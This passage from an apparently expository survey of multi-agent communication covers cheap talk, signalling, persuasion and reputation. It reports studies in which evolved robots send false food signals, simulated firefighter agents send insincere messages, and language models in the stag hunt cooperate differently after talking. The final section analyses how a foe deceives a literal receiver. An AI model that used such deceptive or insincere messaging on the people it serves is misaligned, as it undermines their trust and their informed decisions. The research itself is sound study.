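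Sending growls solves the problem only if the agents mishear independently. If an echo misleads both of them in the same way, the second report adds no evidence. In the extreme case in which both always hear the same thing, *i* would know of four growls at step 5, not seven, and its belief should be 0.84. But agents with identical observations have less need of messages, because they can coordinate using what they both see. Goldman and Zilberstein suggest that two robots could agree in advance to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't, which would require no messages on the day.

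### Paying for messages

Messages may take up bandwidth, use computing time or, as Goldman and Zilberstein note, reveal information to competitors. A message is then worth sending only if the expected gain in the team's reward outweighs these drawbacks.

In the one-move game above, the first report raises the average reward by 11.5 points and the second by only 3.3. If each message reduces the reward by 5 points, only one agent should speak. But if the other can answer before they move, the team can do better by having it answer only when it heard the opposite growl. The answer then raises their expected reward by 13 points, because both listen for −2 instead of opening a door for an average of −15. When the growls agree, the first agent can infer this from the other's silence. The agents still average the full 12.8 points before deducting for messages, but they send an average of 1.26 messages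 instead of 2.

Some methods for building teams of agents neglect communication costs. Joint intentions theory, an influential account of teamwork, requires team members to make sure they share certain beliefs, whatever the cost. Agents that use STEAM, a practical system based on this theory, weigh the costs before sending a message. Pynadath and Tambe compared STEAM with the best possible policy and found that its agents still sent too many messages in a wide range of situations.

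### Messages that go missing

Agents can save messages by giving silence a meaning, but this works only if messages reliably arrive. Suppose the second agent heard the opposite growl and says so, but its answer gets lost. The second agent then listens, as planned, while the first takes the silence for agreement and opens a door alone, for an average reward of −46. Under a plan without answers, both would have opened the same door, for an average of −15. If more than about 30% of answers get lost, the team does better with a plan that doesn't use them.

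Garbled messages damage coordination more than they damage the evidence the messages carry. If one report in ten arrives reversed, a reported growl is correct 78% of the time instead of 85%, and a receiver that allows for this can still learn a good deal about the tiger. But in the plan where one agent reports and both open the same door, every reversed report sends them to different doors. The average reward falls from 9.5 to −1.5, which is barely better than not communicating.

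A team's best plan with an unreliable channel is at least as good as its best plan without communication, because the team can always ignore the messages. However, if the agents choose a plan by assuming that every message arrives intact, an unreliable channel can make that plan perform much worse.

In *Improving Uncoordinated Collaboration in Partially Observable Domains with Imperfect Simultaneous Action Communication*, Valtazanos and Steedman (2014) argue that agents should not depend on exchanging observations. Lost and delayed messages leave each agent with outdated information about the world. Agents built by different people may also interpret the same observation differently, for instance when several teams send their own robots to a disaster site.

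In one method, each agent broadcasts its action as it takes it. The message arrives too late for its teammates to use in that step, but it helps them predict what the agent will do next. They treat it as a hint, so a missing or corrupted message makes the prediction less accurate but doesn't break the plan. In tests on a box-pushing task and a task with several robots in a kitchen, the method did better than planning without communication at most noise levels, although that is an easier baseline to beat than exchanging observations.

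### When friends send false messages

Sharing a goal removes the motive to lie only if the receiver responds to messages in the best way. If the receiver doesn't, the sender may get a better result for both agents by saying something false.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems* (Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues, 2022) simulates teams of firefighters that may have to leave to refill their suppressant tanks. A firefighter can't see whether the others are still there. It can tell them that it has suppressant, is nearly out, or is out, or it can stay silent. All the firefighters share the reward for each fire they put out. Large fires bring a bigger reward than small ones but need several firefighters at once.

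Each firefighter in the simulation reasons one layer deep, so it treats its teammates as literal receivers. It assumes they will take "have suppressant" to mean it will fight the largest fire, and "nearly out" to mean it will choose a smaller one. A firefighter that plans to fight the largest fire with a half-empty tank therefore has a reason to claim it has plenty of suppressant.

At the start, the simulated firefighters' tanks were full and they mostly said so. Later, their messages matched what they were about to do more closely than how much suppressant they had left. The firefighters seem to have chosen messages for their effect on a literal receiver, as Kakarlapudi and colleagues conclude. Such a message is insincere, but under the definition used here it isn't deceptive if the sender expects it to give the receiver a correct belief about what the sender will do.

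The effect on the team's reward varied. Kakarlapudi and colleagues compared firefighters that could send messages with otherwise identical ones that couldn't, in three situations:

- Two firefighters each had a small fire that they could put out alone, and there was a larger one that needed both. Those with messages dealt with the shared fire first and earned more.
- Three firefighters faced two fires that needed two of them and one that needed all three. Those with messages earned *less*.
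- The fires were bigger, and the team included both ground crews and helicopters. Those with messages again earned more.

In the second situation, messages encouraged the firefighters to start with the fire that needed all three. They often failed because one ran out of suppressant or changed its mind, while the smaller fires burned out. This is consistent with the argument that free messages cannot lower the best attainable reward, because the firefighters were not following the best plan. They chose their actions using a limited number of simulated futures and a simplified model of one another, and the messages made them too confident that the others would stay.

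Raising the penalty for sending a message from 0 to 1 made the firefighters send fewer messages, but their rewards didn't fall significantly. Many of the messages they sent when there was no penalty must have done little to increase their rewards.

### Learning a code from scratch

All the teams described so far started with messages that already had a meaning. Agents that have to develop their own code may fail to find a good one, even if their rewards are identical and sending messages doesn't reduce those rewards.

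Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, studied this in a simple game. The sender sees the state and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action, and both get the same reward. In one of the games they generated at random, the rewards are:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.715 |
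| 2 | 0.180 | 1 | 0.734 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.307 | 1 |

If the sender uses a different message for each state, the receiver can always take the right action, and both earn 1. But at first the messages are random, so the receiver learns to take action 3, which does reasonably well in every state and averages 0.82. Once the receiver takes action 3 whatever the message, the sender has no reason to develop a code, and the agents have learned a babbling equilibrium.

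Agents can also get stuck using messages that distinguish only some of the states. Suppose state 1 has its own message, but states 2 and 3 share one. The receiver responds to the shared message with action 3, and the average reward is 0.91. The receiver can't improve on this, because action 3 is the best response when it can't tell the two states apart. If no message leads the receiver to take action 2, the sender can't improve on it either, and both would have to change at the same time to do better.

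Bhatt and Buro found this in experiments with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice and usually makes the choice with the highest estimate. In some runs, the sender used the same message for two states and the receiver settled for the safe action. The agents had the most trouble reaching the best code in games where the safe action earned almost as much reward as the right one, because telling the states apart gained them little.

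Their remedy changes how the sender chooses. Instead of the message with the highest estimated reward, it sends the one from which a receiver who knew the sender's habits would be most likely to infer the true state:

chosen message = the *m* with the highest *P(s | m)*

where *s* is the state that the sender sees. The sender calculates this probability by Bayes' rule from its own current preferences among messages. If it prefers message B in both state 2 and state 3, and the two are equally likely, B points to state 2 with probability only 0.5. An unused message C gets a probability of 1 by convention, so the sender tries C. Once C has become the preferred message for one of the two states, B is the clearer message for the other, and the receiver can learn a separate response to each.

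The receiver needs only ordinary Q-learning. With this change, the agents found the best code in nearly all runs, in games with three states and in games with 32. In the *climbing game*, a standard test of coordination, they needed about 300 rounds.

The remedy makes the sender use every available message, whether or not the rewards encourage it. This is sensible when sending messages carries no penalty and the agents know they share a goal. If messages did carry a penalty, the sender would lose reward by making distinctions that don't affect the receiver's action. If the receiver had other goals, the sender would be giving away information that the receiver could use against it.

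Bhatt and Buro also tried the method in a harder game in which two agents look for treasure in a set of tunnels. One agent can easily see where the treasure is but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but may have to search every tunnel. The highest reward without communication is about 13. Agents trained in the ordinary way averaged 11.6 and got above 13 in 5 of 12 runs. With the new rule for choosing messages, they averaged 14.3 and got above 13 in 11 runs. An earlier method by Eccles and colleagues, which adds a training bonus for informative messages, did better still. When Bhatt and Buro ran it, it averaged 16.5 and got above 13 in all 12 runs. The sender can only estimate what its messages would reveal in a world this complex, and Bhatt and Buro expect better estimates to improve their results.

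## How much can be credibly said when interests partly conflict

A team loses nothing by being honest, because a lie can't improve a plan that is already best for all its members. That changes when the sender wants the receiver to act slightly differently than the receiver would if it knew the state. The receiver then has reason to doubt what it hears, although both would lose if it ignored the sender entirely. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a sender can credibly say.

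### An adviser who wants to spend more

Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives spending on a public project as a typical application. Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $1 million. An adviser knows the right amount, but a minister who doesn't know it sets the budget. The minister wants to spend exactly the right amount. The adviser always wants to spend $50,000 more, and the minister knows this. Economists call this $50,000 difference the sender's *bias*.

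In millions of dollars, with *θ* for the right amount, *a* for the budget and *b* = 0.05 for the bias, the payoffs are

minister: −(*a* − *θ*)²

adviser: −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)²

Exact figures don't work in this game. If the minister believed them, the adviser would add $50,000 to each. If he subtracted $50,000 to compensate, she would add $100,000, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that she can still be credible if she is vague. When the minister responds to only a few different messages, the next exaggeration up may push the budget further than she wants. With a bias of 0.05, there is an equilibrium with three messages:

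| Message | Right amount ($ million) | Budget the minister sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The minister always picks the middle of the interval, which is his best guess. If the right amount is 0.1, the adviser would like 0.15. Saying "low" gets her 0.067, which is 0.083 less than she wants, while "medium" gets her 0.3, which is 0.15 more, so she truthfully says "low". If the right amount is 0.133, she would like 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3. The cut between "low" and "medium" is at 0.133 because she is indifferent between the two messages there.

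The same condition explains why each interval is longer than the one below it. At a cut, the adviser's preferred budget is *b* above the cut and halfway between the two budgets on offer, so the higher budget must be 2*b* further from the cut than the lower one. Each budget is in the middle of its interval, so the higher interval must be 4*b* longer, which is 0.2 here. The adviser can therefore be fairly precise about small projects but has to be vague about large ones, where the minister suspects exaggeration.

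The minister's mean squared error is the sum of the cubed interval lengths, divided by 12, or 0.016. Without messages, he would always spend $500,000, and his error would be 0.083. The three vague messages therefore remove about four fifths of his error.

### How the bias limits the message

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a wide range of payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected false statements in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, but the theorem stands. The number of intervals is always limited, as Wolitzky explains. For any two budgets that the adviser can obtain, there is some right amount at which she is indifferent between them. At that amount, her preferred budget and the minister's both lie between those two budgets. Since the preferred budgets are *b* apart, the two obtainable budgets must be at least *b* apart.

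The table below shows the most informative equilibria in the uniform case. The last column gives the minister's error if he lets the adviser set the budget.

| Bias | Number of intervals | Minister's error with messages | Minister's error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
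| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

With a bias of 0.25, the second interval would have to be 1 longer than the first, which leaves no room for the first. At this bias or any larger one, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the adviser's messages carry no information, even though the adviser and the minister still agree that a bigger project needs a bigger budget.

In every row the minister does better by letting her decide than by listening to her advice, because he then loses only the square of the bias. But he has to commit to accepting her budget. Otherwise he could subtract the bias from it to get the right amount, and if she expects him to do that, they are back to cheap talk. He also has to be right about the size of the bias, because above about 0.29 he does better to ignore her and spend $500,000.

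The limit on precision depends on whether the adviser can exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example in which the only possible amounts are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 could be completely honest, because claiming the next amount up would take the budget 0.2 past what she wants, while telling the truth would leave it only 0.05 short. With a bias of 0.1875, she would have a reason to lie, because claiming the next amount up would bring the budget closer to what she wants.

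Moreno de Barreda gave the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model its own evidence and found that this can make the expert less informative. In a wide range of cases, the receiver's evidence doesn't make up for the loss, and both sides end up worse off. The expert is probably less informative because a receiver with other evidence reacts less to each message, so an exaggeration is less likely to push the receiver's decision further than the expert wants.

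### Why the adviser loses too

The adviser gains nothing on average from her bias. For each message, the minister sets the budget at the average of the amounts for which she sends it, so he does not overspend on average. Her loss is the minister's error plus the square of her bias, or 0.016 + 0.0025 = 0.018. If she always gave exact figures and he believed them, her loss would be 0.0025.

So before she learns the right amount, she would swap her freedom to exaggerate for being believed. Promising to be honest doesn't help, because once she knows the right amount, she would like the minister to believe it is higher.

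The two sides also agree that the equilibrium with three intervals is best on average. With a bias of 0.05, the others are a babbling equilibrium and one with two intervals, divided at 0.4. Wolitzky presents an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the one with three. Suppose the right amount is 0, so that the adviser wants 0.05. In the two-interval equilibrium, saying "low" gets her a budget of 0.2, which is 0.15 more than she wants. She would rather admit that the project needs nothing, and the minister has no reason to doubt this from an adviser biased toward larger budgets. With three intervals, "low" gets her 0.067, which she prefers to the 0 she would get by admitting the truth.

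Agents don't always reveal as much as an equilibrium allows. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally, the applicant, knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco, the firm, can hire her for either task or as a manager who chooses the task herself. If she is a manager, she and Rayco each get 3. If she is hired for the right task, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If she is hired for the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco gets −2. In one equilibrium, she names the right task before Rayco hires her. But she would rather say "I won't tell you", because an uninformed Rayco would make her a manager. The revealing equilibrium survives only if Rayco interprets everything she could say, including a refusal, as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd between people who both speak English.

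### When every sender wants the same thing

In another version of the job example, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. Her payoff is 2 in the demanding job, while in the undemanding one it is 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. A low-ability Sally would therefore make the same claims as a high-ability one, so Rayco learns nothing from them.

A sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's can sometimes make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. If the value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, then naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. The result may be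 fragile, because a seller with a private reason to get rid of one good, such as a full warehouse, might recommend that good even if it is the worse one.

### A channel that loses messages

Unreliable messages can help both sides when the sender is biased, although they can only harm a team. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe an example by Myerson in which a sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver learns the state. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the sender stayed silent or the pigeon got lost. This doubt makes the receiver react less strongly to silence, so the sender is willing to stay silent when it has nothing to report.

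Blume and colleagues also work through the adviser's problem with a bias of 0.1. Without noise, the best equilibrium has two intervals and an error of 0.0308. If noise replaces one message in 126 at random, an equilibrium with three intervals becomes possible. A message that means "very low" might now be an accident, so the receiver responds with 0.1 instead of 0.02. The higher response makes a sender with an upward bias willing to admit to very low states. The error falls to 0.0300, including the mistakes that the noise causes. The gain is small, but for a bias between 0.25 and 0.5, noise allows some communication where none is possible without it.

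### Announcing what you will do

Agents also talk about their own plans. The receiver then wants to know what the sender will do, and the sender can still change its mind after speaking. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for whether to believe an announcement:

- It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.
- It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

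Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to. Her announcement is credible for two reasons. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. And if she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe the announcement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement that one will cooperate is not credible, for two reasons. Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that one gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan wants Roberto to believe that she will work hard whatever she plans to do, and even if he believes her, she does better by not working hard.

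Aumann (1990) objected that an announcement can be self-committing and still not be credible. In his example, which Farrell and Rabin turn into a hunt, Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. The first number in each cell is Artemis's payoff:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

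Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best to keep her word, for a payoff of 9 instead of 8. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because without competition she gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same announcement whatever she planned, so Aumann concludes that Calliope should learn nothing from it. Calliope also has a lot to lose, since hunting stag is her better choice only if she thinks the probability that Artemis will join her is above 7/8.

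The objection depends on the one extra point that a rabbit hunter gets when the other hunts stag. If hunting rabbits alone earned 6 points, Artemis would want Calliope to believe the announcement only when it was true.

Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force, but they suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt. They stress that an announcement can change what the speaker wants to do, because it changes what she expects the listener to do. If Artemis speaks before she has made up her mind, she has no hidden plan to lie about, and once she thinks Calliope believes her, she prefers stag. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with people by varying whether the speaker made her announcement before or after choosing. Announcements helped pairs reach the better outcome when they came before the choice, and helped much less when they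 came after. Antitrust law seems to reflect the same view of talk. It forbids firms from discussing a joint restriction of output, even though each firm wants the other to comply whatever it intends to do itself. Farrell and Rabin note that experiments generally support the law's position.

If both sides speak, credible announcements can cancel each other out. Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they announce different plans, neither knows whether to give way. Rabin showed that with enough rounds of talk, each can expect at least what they would get from the other's favourite outcome, because either can give up and tell the other to choose.

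### Paying to be believed

When words alone aren't credible, a sender may still convince the receiver by doing something that a dishonest sender wouldn't find worthwhile. Take the Sally who always wants the demanding job, and suppose Rayco gives it only to applicants who have taken a course that lowers their payoff by 1.5. A high-ability Sally takes the course, because 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 is more than the 0 she gets in the undemanding job. A low-ability Sally would also end up with 0.5, but she gets 1 without the course, so she doesn't take it. Rayco can therefore tell the two apart by whether they took the course, even if it teaches nothing.

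The costly signal works here because a high-ability Sally has more to gain. In Spence's original model of education, which Sobel describes, all workers want the higher wage equally, but able workers find studying easier. Zahavi used the same argument for animals. Oversized antlers are a handicap that only a strong deer can survive, so they are reliable evidence of strength. In general, a costly signal works only if sending it is easier, or more rewarding, for the senders it is supposed to identify. If a course became equally easy for everyone and reduced their payoffs by less than 1, low-ability applicants would take it too.

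The other weakness is waste. To keep low-ability applicants out, the course must reduce payoffs by at least 1, however few such applicants there are. Suppose only one applicant in 1,000 has low ability. Without a signal, Rayco would give everyone the demanding job, and each applicant would get 2. If Rayco insists on the course, 999 able applicants each give up 1.5 so that it can identify the one who isn't. Sobel calls this an unreasonable property of the standard prediction and thinks an outcome in which nobody signals may be more plausible in such cases.

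### When lying itself carries a penalty

Most models of communication assume either that lying has no drawback in itself or that it is impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies the cases in between, where a lie might bring a fine, take effort to fabricate or make the liar uncomfortable. Such drawbacks do seem to affect people, since Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which participants did better than they could have if everyone had lied when it was to their advantage.

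Suppose the adviser loses *k* times the square of the gap between her claim and the truth, so that each extra dollar of exaggeration adds more to the penalty than the last. If the scale has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which she overstates every amount by *b*/*k* and the minister subtracts the same. If *b*, her bias, is 0.05 and *k* is 0.5, she says $400,000 when the right amount is $300,000, and he spends $300,000. Claiming more would bring the budget closer to what she wants, but the extra penalty would outweigh the gain. Her statements are insincere but deceive nobody, because the minister can work out the exact amount.

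Her own loss is 0.0075, much less than the 0.018 she loses with cheap talk, even though it includes a penalty of 0.005 for lies that he sees through. But a smaller penalty rate *k* leads to bigger exaggerations. With *k* = 0.01, she would have to overstate every amount by $5 million, and her loss from the penalty would rise to 0.25. With *k* = 0.5, a new minister who took her figures at face value would overspend by $100,000 every time, twice as much as she wants him to.

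The amount an adviser can claim usually has an upper limit. If that limit is $1 million, advisers with the largest projects all claim it, and the minister can't tell them apart. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, considers senders who can use both messages that carry no penalty and claims that are penalized if false, and shows that the model comes arbitrarily close to ordinary cheap talk as the penalty shrinks. But even a tiny penalty can affect which equilibrium to expect. If higher states always lead to claims at least as high, only the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium remains as the penalty approaches zero.

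### Evidence the receiver can check

Suppose a sender can prove what it knows, and can withhold evidence but not forge it. Grossman and Milgrom each showed that the sender may then reveal all its evidence. Take four sellers whose goods have quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a buyer who pays the expected quality. If all four stayed silent, the buyer would pay 2.5, so the seller with quality 4 proves its quality. The average of the silent sellers then falls to 2, so the seller with quality 3 does the same. The average falls again to 1.5, so the seller with quality 2 also proves its quality. Only the worst seller has no reason to speak, and the buyer correctly takes silence to mean quality 1.

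The argument holds only if the evidence can expose the kind of lie the sender wants to tell. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she meets a given standard. She can't prove that she is no better than that, because the listener may think she is making mistakes on purpose. Asking her to play can therefore expose a weak player who wants to seem good, but not a good player who wants to seem weak.

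The receiver also has to know that the sender has the evidence. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller has proof of its quality only half the time. A seller with proof that it is good shows it, and all other sellers stay silent. After silence, the buyer should believe that the product is good with probability 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. A seller hiding proof that the product is bad benefits because the buyer can't distinguish them from a seller with no proof. The foe that reported only two of its six growls relies on similar doubt about how much evidence it has. If the receiver knew there were six, it would ask about the other four.

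A second sender can make messages credible without proof. If two advisers both know the right amount, the minister can follow them when they agree and choose a budget that both would hate when they don't, so neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky notes that this requires a budget that is bad for both advisers, which may not exist if their biases are large. It also assumes that honest advisers always agree. Two friends who each independently hear the tiger correctly 85% of the time would disagree 25.5% of the time, and the receiver would punish them even if both were honest.

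### Committing to a rule in advance

The adviser in the budget example would gain by being honest but can't make herself do it once she knows the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask what a sender would choose if it could bind itself before learning the state. The sender announces to the receiver a rule for which messages it will send in which states, and then has to follow it. If the adviser could bind herself this way, she would choose complete honesty, because all she can gain is a smaller error.

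Other senders would commit to something less honest. In an example from Li and colleagues, a professor writes recommendation letters. Suppose a third of the students are strong, the professor wants every student to find a job, and a recruiter hires a student only if the chance that the student is strong is at least one half. Without commitment, the professor would recommend everyone, the recruiter would ignore the letters, and nobody would get a job. If the professor commits to honest letters, a third of the students get jobs. But the professor can do better by committing to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. Two thirds of the students then get letters, and half of those are strong, so the recruiter hires everyone with a letter.

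The letters are credible and the recruiter fully understands them, but the recruiter does no better than without them, because the losses from bad hires cancel the gains from good ones. Commitment makes the message credible, but the sender decides how much of the benefit to share with the receiver.

The professor's rule for writing letters is hard to make binding. Each time the professor meets a weak student, a letter would help that student, and a recruiter who sees only the letters can't check whether the professor followed the rule. Li and colleagues had language models play the professor and the recruiter, and used an algorithm to search for better prompts for each. Their results matched the theory in the classic examples, but they built the commitment into the game. They suggest that in a long relationship the two sides come to know each other's habits, which has an effect similar to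 commitment.

### Reputation

A sender that expects to give advice again has a reason to be honest now. If there is always a 90% chance of another consultation, the sender can expect nine more. If the receiver stops listening after catching the sender in a lie, the sender loses the value of its influence in all nine, so it should lie only if it gains more than that from the lie.

The threat of being ignored deters lying less well if the receiver can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. A friend that hears correctly 85% of the time is wrong the other 15%, so a receiver that stops listening after one false message will soon stop listening to friends. If it forgives more false messages, foes can pass off lies as honest mistakes. A foe can also tell the truth until a lie is worth more to it than its reputation.

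An adviser who shares the listener's interests may still lie to protect her reputation. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who advises on affirmative action. She isn't racist but has concluded that the policy is bad. A racist adviser would also oppose it, so if she gives her honest opinion, she may look racist and lose her influence. She may therefore recommend the policy even though she thinks it is harmful.

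The effect doesn't depend on her being wrong. Suppose the minister thinks his adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who judges projects correctly 85% of the time, or a biased adviser, who recommends every project. If he expects friends to be honest, he should update as follows once he learns how good the project was:

| Advice | Project turns out | Probability that the adviser is a friend |
|---|---|---|
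| "Spend" | good | 0.46 |
| "Spend" | bad | 0.13 |
| "Don't spend" | good or bad | 1 |

The minister trusts a friend slightly less after she correctly recommends a good project, because a biased adviser would have recommended it too. If she wrongly advises against it, the minister trusts her completely. So a friend who thinks the project is good may speak against it to have more influence over later decisions. This is insincere but not deceptive in the sense used here, because she hopes to gain from the minister's true belief that she is a friend. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information. Because she wants that reputation only so that the minister will take her good advice later, the problem can arise between two people with identical preferences.

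### Robots and learning programs

Experiments with artificial agents let researchers set the degree of conflict directly. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano and colleagues, 2007) describes the robots that evolved false food signals. These robots could tell food from poison only at close range, but each could produce a blue light that the others saw from further away.

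The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically alike, and whether the best individuals or the best colonies were selected for breeding. Either similar genes or selection by colony was enough for reliable signals to evolve. In both cases, a robot that led another to food helped spread its own genes. The false signals evolved among unrelated robots that competed as individuals, and their colonies did worse as a result. The colonies that communicated reliably developed several systems, some more efficient than others. Common interest wasn't enough to produce the best code, because an established system kept better ones from evolving.

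Floreano and colleagues compared a few distinct conditions, whereas Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied the conflict gradually in a game based on Crawford and Sobel's. The sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and each wants the receiver to choose a point close to its own target. The receiver doesn't know where the targets are. The agents' interests are the same when the targets coincide and fully opposed when the targets are on opposite sides of the circle, because moving towards one target then means moving away from the other.

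Agents trained with standard learning methods learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. Earlier researchers had found that self-interested agents failed to learn to use cheap talk in a negotiation game. Noukhovitch and colleagues traced this failure to the game, in which the agents didn't both gain from communicating. When the game was changed slightly so that both gained, the agents learned to communicate. Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, because a message that changes what the receiver does may benefit only the sender. A receiver that is still learning can be manipulated for a while, because it responds to what messages meant earlier in training.

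### Language models in the stag hunt

Language models can use English, so they don't have to invent a code. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each play against a copy of itself in four standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew the other's description. In some games, the agents exchanged messages in English before they moved. In others, they exchanged lists of ten numbers, saw random numbers from a computer, or saw nothing.

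Aumann's objection applies to a stag hunt played by language models. Two stag hunters get 4 each and two rabbit hunters get 2 each, but a rabbit hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag, so even a player who plans to hunt rabbit gains by encouraging the other to hunt stag. In single-round games between a cooperative and a selfish agent, talking in English made cooperation less common for GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 hunted stag 37% of the time after an English conversation and more than 81% of the time in every other condition. Mistral Large hunted stag 27% of the time after talking and about half the time otherwise. In ten-round games, the effect on GPT-4o had reversed by the last round, when its mixed pairs cooperated more if they could talk in English than in any other condition.

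Cheap talk changed how often agents cooperated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where it should make no difference, and the direction of the change varied by model. Among selfish pairs, English messages made GPT-4o agents cooperate more and DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperate less. The DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time after English messages, compared with more than 54% after any kind of number message. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 2% of the time after talking in English and 53% of the time after exchanging decimal numbers.

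Buscemi and colleagues found no pattern in these effects that held across all four models. The rates also don't measure how often the agents lied, since two selfish agents that announce they will defect and then do so have been honest. A model that cooperates by default may simply become more selfish when the prompt gives it a chance to discuss its interests. The models are not the newest (the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024), and pairs of different models might behave differently.

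The results were clearer for messages made of numbers. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's move depended on the most common number in the message it received. In single-round games, they found no significant link in any of 53 tests with random numbers from a computer. The link was significant in 21 of 60 tests when the other agent had written the numbers to communicate, and about as often (23 of 57 tests) when the prompt had asked that agent only for random numbers. Agents asked to communicate mostly repeated numbers from the payoff table, such as the 4 for hunting stag together.

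## How agents with opposed interests deceive

People deceive their enemies, even though standard game theory predicts that cheap talk achieves nothing when one side's gain is always the other side's loss. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) illustrates this puzzle with a greatly simplified account of the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy. They put a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans kept too many forces at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

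*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives the Allies the payoffs below. The Germans get the same numbers with the opposite sign. Calais is closer to England, so the Allies gain more from finding it undefended.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1 | 2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | −1 |

Without messages, each side has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the Germans defend Calais 60% of the time, the Allies attack it 40% of the time, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.2.

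Announcements can't change that average. The Germans can ignore them and keep defending Calais 60% of the time, which holds the Allies to 0.2 whatever they do. The Allies can make the same announcement every time and keep attacking Calais 40% of the time, which guarantees them 0.2. Crawford's version of the argument is that if the Germans learned anything useful from an announcement, they would do better and the Allies would do worse, so the Allies would prefer to reveal nothing useful.

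The same reasoning applies to every two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But it depends on each side having correct expectations about the other's plan. A foe can gain by deceiving only if the receiver is wrong about how the foe chooses its messages or doesn't know whether it is facing a foe.

Crawford points out that if the Allies expected the Germans to fall for the trick, they could have feinted at Normandy and attacked Calais, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. A good explanation of deception should also cover why they chose the lower payoff.

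### Reasoning one step further than the receiver

In one version of the tiger game, the foe gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver's rewards are the same as in the one-agent version, with 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Each agent has heard one growl, which indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, and the receiver has one move left. Opening a door after only one growl is too risky, so without a message the receiver listens and gets −1.

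The foe heard a growl on the right but reports "left". A literal receiver, with a reasoning depth of 0, treats the report as a second growl. If its own growl also came from the left, it is 97% sure that the tiger is behind the left-hand door, so it opens the right-hand one. But the two agents heard growls from opposite sides, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the receiver loses 45 on average. If the receiver's own growl came from the right, the lie cancels it out, and the receiver listens instead of opening a door. An honest report would have let it open the left-hand door for an average gain of 6.7.

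The table shows what the receiver earns on average, over all the growls the two agents might hear:

| How the receiver treats the message | Foe always lies | Foe always tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it | −12.2 | 4.7 |
| Ignores it | −1 | −1 |
| Reverses it | 4.7 | −12.2 |

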